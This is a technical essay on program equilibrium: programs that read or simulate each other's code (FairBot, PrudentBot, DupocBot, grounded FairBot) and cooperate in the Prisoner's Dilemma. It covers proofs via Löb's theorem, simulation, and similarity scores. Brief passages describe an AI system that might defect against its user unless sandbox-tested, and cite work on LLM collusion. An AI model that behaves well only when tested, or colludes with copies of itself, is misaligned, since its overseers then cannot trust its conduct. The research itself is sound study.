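In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have no earlier rounds to learn from. A Bayesian player of this kind assigns the same probability to its twin cooperating whichever move it considers making itself, so both twins defect, as causal decision theorists do.

If the game repeats, twins with the right priors can cooperate forever, as the players in the small class did when each thought the other would probably never defect first. But they cooperate only because they expect a defection to provoke retaliation. After a thousand rounds of identical moves, a player may be almost certain what its twin will do next, but it still treats the two moves in the coming round as independent, given what has happened so far. If it knew this round was the last, it would defect, and so would its twin.

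## Programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other

Causal twins defect in a single round because each treats the other's move as fixed. Suppose instead that each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. A player's choice of program can then change the other program's move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a program equilibrium.

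### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee and Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

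If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2 points. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also avoids a regress, because it compares texts and never runs its opponent.

But a trivial edit destroys this equilibrium, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If one programmer adds a full stop to a comment, the two programs still work the same way, but their texts differ, so both defect. They also defect if the programmers use different languages. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but it would still defect against every suitable program the programmer hadn't thought of.

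### FairBot

It would be better to judge an opponent by what it does, but running its code is risky, since two programs can end up running each other forever, as A and B did. Vladimir Slepnev had the idea of looking for a proof instead, and Barasz and colleagues published the resulting program as FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

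FairBot's move is easy to work out against some opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates, which is simple to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates (assuming that arithmetic proves only true statements), and FairBot defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. This outcome is harder to predict, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this case to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95 per cent expected defection.

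### A proof of Löb's theorem

As before, □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem says that if arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P. The proof relies on three facts about how arithmetic reasons about its own proofs:

- **Checking.** If arithmetic proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof of P line by line.
- **Combining.** Arithmetic proves that if P and P → Q both have proofs, then Q has one too. To get it, write out the two proofs and add Q as the last line.
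- **Checking from inside.** Arithmetic proves □P → □□P. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem of arithmetic.

We also need a sentence about its own provability. The trick that lets a program contain its own text also gives us a sentence Ψ that arithmetic can prove equivalent to

□Ψ → P.

So Ψ means "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Now assume that arithmetic proves □P → P.

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has one too, because the two are equivalent.
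2. By the third fact, □Ψ also has a proof.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves □Ψ → □P.
4. By assumption, arithmetic also proves □P → P. It therefore proves □Ψ → P.
5. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ. So arithmetic proves Ψ, and we no longer have to suppose it.
6. By the first fact, arithmetic proves □Ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give P.

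### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. One more line turns it into a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, and another into a proof that the first one does.
2. The first FairBot's search will find the proof about the second, so the first cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove it. That is, arithmetic proves □P → P.
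4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. Both FairBots find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't use the fact that the two programs are the same, so they could be in different languages.

The proof uses only the rule in each program's code, that finding a certain proof leads to cooperation. Most people expect a regress because they imagine the first FairBot following the second one's search step by step, which would involve following the first one's search, and so on. The proof avoids this because it never follows a search. The only self-reference is in Ψ, which refers to its own proof without including it.

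Two FairBots can only cooperate, although mutual defection also looks consistent. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both would defect only if there were no such proof, and Löb's theorem shows that there is one. When A and B consulted a reflective oracle instead, either outcome was possible.

### FairBot cannot be exploited

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so it never gets 0 as long as arithmetic proves only truths. An opponent that defects against it gets 1, and no opponent can get more than 2. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

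Critch uses this case to challenge causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, the first has already finished its proof by the time the second prints. Printing "defect" would not cause the first to change its move, and it would earn the second an extra point. But a program that did this would have different code, and the first FairBot would have read that code and defected.

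A causal decision theorist can accept much of this, because submitting FairBot affects what the other program reads and so causes that program to cooperate. The disagreement about twins arises again only if the running program can reconsider its move after the other has read its code. FairBot can't, because it never compares the payoffs of its two moves.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is wasteful rather than decent, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated into a form that put them in hospital, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus staying mild. The case would be different,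 Barasz and colleagues add, if the virus could predict its host's choice and mutate accordingly.

Their solution is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof in arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

PrudentBot runs its second test in a stronger system, arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one sentence has no proof also proves that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In the stronger system, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second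 test, and the argument from Löb's theorem then works as before.

The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program, because a program that considers only what it can prove about its opponent's move against itself can't always distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. If arithmetic proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program must then treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike.

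PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but no program does best against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1.

### Searching only for short proofs

When no proof exists, FairBot as described searches forever and never defects, so it isn't quite a program. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

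If *k* is 10, DupocBot can't even prove that CooperateBot cooperates. With a large *k*, one might still worry that any proof about a search through *k*-character texts must itself be longer than *k* characters. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem removes this worry. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let p(k) be the sentence that two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate. Arithmetic proves, for all *k* at once, that

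□ₖp(k) → p(k).

The theorem then says that beyond some threshold, arithmetic proves p(k) for every *k*.

Critch follows the seven steps above while keeping track of the length of each proof. One proof of fixed length covers all values of *k* above the threshold. To apply it to a particular *k*, we add a few lines containing that number, and writing the number takes about one character per digit. Raising *k* from a million to a billion adds three digits to the number but 999 million characters to the length limit, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough. Checking a proof from inside the system also adds length, and the theorem requires that this added length not grow too fast.

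The result extends beyond copies. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate if each is sure to do so when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. The limits on proof length must be large enough and must allow for the length of the opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, with one assuming that arithmetic is consistent and the other that it isn't, as long as the systems have enough in common to prove the cooperation. Oesterheld shows that several proof-searching designs also cooperate with a program that usually simulates its opponent.

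The practical obstacle is that DupocBot searches for a proof in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds for any search order, so a program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could cooperate on an ordinary computer. But nobody knows how large the limit *k* has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem, and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and finding the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

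### When cooperation is the default

CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects. If *k* is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems kinder than DupocBot and never takes advantage of a cooperator. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions planning to open their records to each other should first move from CupodBot's rule to DupocBot's.

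They couldn't determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit. They expected DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate, and hoped to argue from symmetry, since each program is the other with cooperation and defection swapped. That argument fails because the proof checker inside the programs doesn't swap the two moves.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solve this by adding two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof, including in the names of programs, produces another valid proof of the same length.

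1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Swapping the moves turns either proof into the other, so the two searches succeed together or fail together.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved something false, namely that CupodBot cooperates.
4. So both searches fail, and each program makes its default move. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

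This holds for every *k*. DupocBot's opponent cooperates, but DupocBot can't prove it within the limit. The argument only works in a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct a mistake about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. A few more lines then prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. By the bounded Löb theorem, it is therefore provable that DIMCID defects, whoever the opponent is.

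This is the trap from the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent rejects an option because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects that option. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" avoids this trap. When it finds a proof, it cooperates, so the condition in the statement is met and its opponent must cooperate too, which means the program is never exploited. Critch and colleagues proved that two such programs cooperate with each other.

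### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. About 96,000 of these lines prove that the proof system can check its own proofs with limited resources, which earlier work had assumed. Lean checks proofs of what each program would do. The programs never run their searches, because that would take far too long.

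Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. The formalisation settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails, which matters whenever a program makes its default move because its search found nothing.

Such a proof can be too long for the limit. For example, a program might look for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, but no proof of *k* characters or fewer can show that it does.

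The nine unsettled pairings depend on whether one program can prove, within its own limit, that the other's search will find no proof. If it can, then the proof system can show in roughly *n* characters that it contains no contradiction of *n* characters or fewer, but nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

PrudentBot faces the same difficulty, because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to bounded programs with suitable limits. Duclaux and colleagues find that if PrudentBot uses the same limit for both its searches, the outcome depends on the open question of whether the proofs of failure are short enough. Two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if they are and defect if they aren't. The original PrudentBot could move to a stronger system for its second test, but a bounded one would need a larger limit.

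### Knowing only part of the other program

These results all assume that each program reads the other's complete code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that program equilibrium has remained largely theoretical, because learning agents usually store their strategies in neural networks with millions of parameters that other agents cannot interpret. They instead have language models write the strategies as ordinary code and revise them after reading the opponent's code.

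Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only probabilities for which program they are facing. Their modified DupocBot applies its usual test to each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of those that pass, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level. Suppose it assigns a probability of 50 per cent to DupocBot, 35 per cent to CooperateBot and 15 per cent to DefectBot. The first two pass, for a total of 85 per cent, so it cooperates if the required level is 80 per cent. If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, it gets 0. DupocBot therefore loses its protection against exploitation when it has only partial knowledge of its opponent.

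Some kinds of partial knowledge of an opponent's program are useless. Suppose each player can always find a substitute program that makes whatever move the player wants but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the players don't randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that leaves only mutual defection, because a player could replace a cooperating program with a lookalike that defects, and the opponent would still cooperate. Knowing a program's author, length and language, for example, doesn't help if a defecting program could share all three.

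They also calculated equilibria for a set of eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes on average. In one version, programs that behave alike are harder to tell apart. If programs require 50 per cent confidence before cooperating, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once transparency reaches 14 per cent. If they require 80 per cent confidence, transparency must reach 48 per cent, and if they require certainty, it must be complete. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation whenever it was an equilibrium.

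These thresholds assume that the proofs of failure are too long to find. If those proofs are short enough, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but also in some isolated ranges of low transparency.

### Several equilibria

Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A player whose opponent submits DefectBot can't get more than 1, and does no better by submitting FairBot than by submitting DefectBot.

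Some program equilibria give the players unequal payoffs. Suppose one player submits a program X that cooperates with probability 0.6 if its opponent's code is exactly Y, and otherwise defects. The other submits Y, which cooperates if its opponent's code is exactly X, and otherwise defects. The first player expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points, and the second only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The second player still has no reason to switch, because any other program would face defection and get at most 1. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a general result that shows how wide a range of payoffs program equilibria can support.

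FairBot avoids such bargaining in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its programmer has already decided which outcome it should try to prove. That decision is harder when there are several good outcomes, as there are for the two friends choosing between a film and a board game. If one friend's program tries to prove that the other will come to the film, while the other's program tries to prove that the first will come to the board game, both may fail even though the friends would rather be together than apart. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn such games into bargaining problems without showing how to solve them.

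## Programs that simulate each other and stop the regress

Programs A and B never halted because each ran the other and neither had a condition for stopping. Proof-searching programs like FairBot avoid this by proving things about their opponents instead of running them. But as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, such proofs may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. The alternative is to keep simulating and add something that ends the chain of simulations.

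### Stopping at a fixed depth

The simplest way to stop the regress is to limit the number of layers. Economists use such a limit in the level-k model, which Nagel proposed in 1995 to explain how people play in experiments. The chain of models ends with a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others at all and may just pick a move at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

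The drawback is that every player believes it reasons exactly one step further than its opponent. When two players at the same level meet, both are wrong. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) mentions overconfidence as one reason people might think this way.

Matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Suppose that level-0 players always play heads.

| Level | Player who wants to match | Player who wants to differ |
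|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

If both players are at level 1, the matcher expects heads but the other player plays tails. If both are at level 2, the other player expects heads but the matcher plays tails. At every level above 0, one player loses because it forecast the wrong move. Reasoning at a higher level doesn't help, because the moves at level 4 are the same as at level 0 and the cycle repeats. For the same reason, an observer of this game can't tell a level-1 player from a level-5 player. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives another example, in which players at levels 0 and 2 make the same proposal.

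In cognitive hierarchy models, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the next one down. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that these players know the relative proportions of the levels below them. But they give zero probability to their own level, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. A player that meets another at its own level therefore has no guarantee that its prior contains a grain of truth.

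In the Prisoner's Dilemma the false model does less harm. Defecting is better whatever the opponent does, so every player from level 1 up defects. A level-2 player wrongly assumes that its twin is at level 1, but still predicts correctly that the twin will defect. Both defect and get 1 point.

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the same construction for agents that act over many steps. An agent that can't see the state of the world directly can assign a probability to each possible state and update it after each observation. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) add a model of the other agent, including its beliefs, to each possible state. They call this an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP). Because no program can exactly compute the best action if the beliefs nest forever, they build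 the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent treats the other as noise in its surroundings, a level-1 agent considers various level-0 models of the other, and so on.

Their example is a game with two doors. Opening the door with the prize earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so the agent should listen again. After two growls from the left, it is 97 per cent sure and should open the right-hand door. But if another agent opened a door between the growls, the game has put the tiger behind a random door again, and the first growl no longer helps locate it. A level-0 agent can only assume a fixed chance of this in every round, while a level-1 agent can work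 out when the other has probably heard enough to open a door.

An agent at level *l* with *M* models at each level has to solve about M^l planning problems, or about 10,000 for ten models and four levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also accept that such an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

A fixed simulation depth can also be exploited when programs read each other's code. Suppose A has a counter set to 10. It runs its opponent against a version of A with the counter at 9, which runs the opponent against a version at 8, and so on down to 0, where A cooperates. An opponent can read the counter, defect if it is at 10 and cooperate if it is lower. The opponent then cooperates in A's simulation, where the counter is at 9, so A cooperates and gets 0, while the real opponent defects and gets 3.

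### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the counter with a random stopping rule. His program, grounded FairBot, cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against grounded FairBot and copies the resulting move. The simulated opponent gets the same code as input as the real one, so it can't detect whether it is being simulated.

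When two grounded FairBots meet:

1. The first either cooperates at once or starts a simulation of the second.
2. The simulated second either cooperates at once or starts a simulation of the first, and so on.
3. The probability that the chain reaches *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability one. With ε = 0.05, it reaches 100 simulations about 0.6 per cent of the time.
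4. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty.

The chain has an expected length of 1/ε runs, including the original program's. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, 19 of them simulations.

The random stop also removes the multiplicity that remained when A and B consulted an oracle. If the two programs cooperate with probabilities *x* and *y*, then

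x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x.

The only solution is x = y = 1. If ε were zero, any probabilities with x = y would be a solution. The result also depends on the default action. Two programs that defected outright with probability ε and otherwise copied each other would always defect, for any ε above zero.

Even an opponent that runs grounded FairBot and does the opposite causes no contradiction. The chain of simulations still ends, because grounded FairBot eventually cooperates without running its opponent. Grounded FairBot cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.51 at ε = 0.05.

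### Why defecting doesn't pay

Suppose that a player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability *y* against grounded FairBot. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 points to me and my own defection is worth 1, so the player expects

2[ε + (1 − ε)y] + (1 − y) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)y.

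Against a grounded FairBot, a program that always defects earns 1 + 2ε, which is 1.1 at ε = 0.05, and one that always cooperates earns 2. If ε is below ½, the payoff rises with *y*, the program's probability of cooperating. No program then does better than one that always cooperates, so two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium.

Grounded FairBot cooperates one time in twenty against that defector, so it gets 0.95, where the proof-based FairBot would get 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, a defector gets 1.02 and the expected chain is 100 runs. In a 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Daniel Filan objects that this is wasteful, since the two programs keep simulating each other without gaining any information. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running the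 whole chain.

The random stop gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, note that an agent that others can simulate can't be sure whether it is real or simulated. Suppose such an agent faces grounded FairBot and cares only about what its real self earns. If it is simulated, cooperating causes the real grounded FairBot to cooperate, which gains its real self 2 points, and if it is real, cooperating loses it 1 point. An agent that thinks the two are about equally likely should therefore cooperate.

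Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. Cooperating outright is like tit-for-tat's cooperation in the first round of a repeated game, and copying the simulated move is like responding to the previous round, except that the earlier rounds are imaginary. Other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs the same way if they depend only on the opponent's last move.

Like tit-for-tat and the proof-based FairBot, grounded FairBot doesn't exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld tells Filan that this may be wise, because an apparently naive opponent could be part of a scheme. For example, the other player might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot gets 3 points against it but at most 1 against the second program, which defects. So exploitation does better on average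 only if the other player chooses CooperateBot more than half the time. Filan replies that most things in the world, such as his water bottle, aren't part of any scheme, and that people do enter badly written programs in tournaments. Oesterheld concedes the point about tournaments. I don't think there is a general answer, because the right move depends on who wrote the opponent and why, which its code may not reveal.

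Several proof-searching designs also cooperate with the simulating program Grounded FairBot. A design that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" finds one easily, because Grounded FairBot either cooperates anyway or copies what the other program does. Both programs then cooperate.

### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents. But each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, and the simulations multiply faster than they stop. If *h* is the probability that the whole process halts, then

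h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

When ε is below ½, the halting probability is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, the programs have about a 5 per cent chance of ever making a move.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives 1 point to everyone, including itself, or takes 2 points for itself. If the others each copy a randomly chosen opponent, a player who always defects gains 1 point directly. But at ε = 0.05, each of the others defects with probability 0.90, so the defector loses about 1.8 points. Cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to ⅓.

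This works because defecting punishes everybody. In other games a punishment must target a particular player, and simulating one opponent may not be enough to identify whom to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, player 2 may have defected first, or may only be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

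1. A program looks for the first number below ε. If it is at the top of the list, the program makes its opening move without simulating anyone.
2. Otherwise, the program runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened copies of the list. Removing one number shows what they would have done one round earlier, removing two shows the round before that, and so on.
3. All the simulations have the same stopping point ahead of them, and each is closer to it than the program that started it. So the process must end.
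4. The program now has a complete history of an imaginary repeated game, and chooses its move in response.

Many of these simulations are duplicates, so storing and reusing their results keeps the expected running time finite. Without storage, it is infinite when ε is small, even though the programs halt with probability one.

Programs of this kind can sustain almost every outcome that programs comparing each other's code can. Cooper and colleagues prove that they can achieve, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* reaches a similar result with a device that lets the players jointly watch a simulation of their own situation. The simulated players can usually watch a further simulation, but the device has a small chance of failing at each level.

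The shared list requires the players to agree in advance on a source of random numbers and, for the exact correspondence with a repeated game, on the value of ε. They may also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, even for a harmless purpose such as choosing a password, an example from the interview with Filan.

### Private randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, it can still simulate the others by running them on those numbers. But each program then simulates its own version of the game. One may simulate a defection and punish it while another simulates everyone cooperating.

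Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, they can enforce a split that gives everyone 9, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a thief.

Suppose that the first pirate steals three quarters of the time, at random. The other two simulate her separately, so each sees a theft at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what she really does. They both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. When she steals, she therefore gets at least

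9 × 9/16 + 14 × 7/16 = 11.19

on average. Including the times when she cooperates, her average is at least 10.75, so stealing pays. If the others respond by stealing too, she still averages at least 10.66. With a shared list, the other two would have seen the same thefts and hired their lawyers together.

Cooper and colleagues prove that these pirates can't sustain full cooperation without shared randomness if their programs learn about one another only by simulation and don't punish by refusing to halt. This problem doesn't arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, because the punishers then don't need to act together. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 has this property, so twins can cooperate with private randomness.

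A program can sometimes make up for an opponent's private randomness by simulating the opponent more than once. For example, one player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a second player, in which case they double to 6. The second player can then return 4 dollars or keep everything. If the first player sends the money whenever a single simulation of the second is fair, the second gains by sometimes being greedy. If it is greedy a quarter of the time, it receives the money with probability ¾ and then keeps 3 dollars on average, so it earns ¾ × 3 = 2.25 dollars overall, compared with 2 for always being fair. If the first player requires two independent simulations to be fair, the same strategy earns only 9/16 × 3 = 1.69 dollars, and any other chance of greed also earns less than 2. The first player can run both simulations without setting off a chain because the second program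 doesn't simulate anyone.

### When simulation costs something

Simulating another player takes computing time. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn their move. In its main example, Alice can entrust 100,000 dollars to an AI system from a company named Bobble. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each gain 25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes 150,000, including Alice's 100,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank in every equilibrium.

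Suppose that Alice can pay 7,000 dollars to test the system in a sandbox, and that the system can't react to being tested. In a new equilibrium, Bobble's system defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. Bobble then expects 25,000 dollars whether the system cooperates or defects, since defecting brings 150,000 one time in six. Alice expects 16,250 whether she tests or not.

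Cheaper tests don't make Alice test more often, because her rate of testing has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay for the tests. Instead, they make Bobble defect less often. If a test costs 1,000 dollars, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time, while Alice still tests five times in six. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away without testing also remains.

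Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, however, only the simulator can benefit. In some games only the simulated player benefits, because it can commit credibly to a move. Simulation hurts both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

Simulation of this kind does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it learns, which is to defect whatever the other player does. Grounded FairBot can use the same information to achieve cooperation only because its programmer has committed it to cooperate with a cooperator instead of exploiting one.

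### Seeing only a similarity score

Agents may have much less information about each other than source code would give them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only a single number measuring how different they are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might notice that they came from the same code base. Neither agent simulates the other, so no regress arises.

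In the main example, each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each agent from between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate.

Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, making the gap 0.1. The other player cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 per cent of the time. The first player cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 per cent of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first player gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 from the other's. It breaks even, so mutual cooperation is only just an equilibrium. If the other's cooperation were worth 3 points instead of 2, the first player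 would lose 0.1 by lowering its threshold.

Any threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. Two players with thresholds of 0.6, for example, cooperate 60 per cent of the time and get 1.6 points each. If both thresholds are zero or below, the players always defect. If the noise follows a bell curve, the only equilibria under the standard payoffs have a shared threshold at or below the curve's peak, so even exact copies cooperate at most half the time.

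A similarity score helps with fairness. Programs that read each other's code could sustain lopsided outcomes, such as the one that gave the players 2.4 and 1.2 points. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, under some natural conditions on the measure of difference, the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar symmetric games have only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium outcome, and it gives both players the same payoff. Without those conditions, a contrived measure can still sustain lopsided outcomes, for instance one that assigns 0 to a single designated pair of agents and 1 to every other pair.

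Finding a cooperative equilibrium by learning is harder. When neural networks started from random settings and took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They became partly cooperative only after being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to make the best response to randomly generated opponents.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead builds similarity between agents into the definition of equilibrium. Each agent assumes that if it departs from the expected strategy, the other will depart in the same way with probability *b*. A set of strategies is in equilibrium if, under this assumption, no agent expects to gain by departing. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, the agents are exact copies.

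In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent departs from mutual cooperation, the other agent matches its move with probability *b*, so it expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b* points instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore stable if *b* is at least ½. An agent that departs from mutual defection expects 2*b* points instead of 1, so defection is stable only if *b* is at most ½. This agrees with the evidential threshold of 0.75 for the average chance of a match, because when *b* is ½, the chance is 1 for an agent that keeps to mutual cooperation and ½ for one that departs.

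## An agent that must trust its later selves

An agent that plans ahead leaves most of its decisions to its later selves. It may also rewrite its own code or build a successor, and the new version may be much more capable. A program in the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to find out what its opponent does in one game, but an agent cannot check everything its successor will do over many years, so it has to approve the successor's way of choosing without seeing the choices. Researchers say that agents of some design "tile" if they approve successors of the same design, because the design repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor.

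### Trusting a reasoner one can't predict

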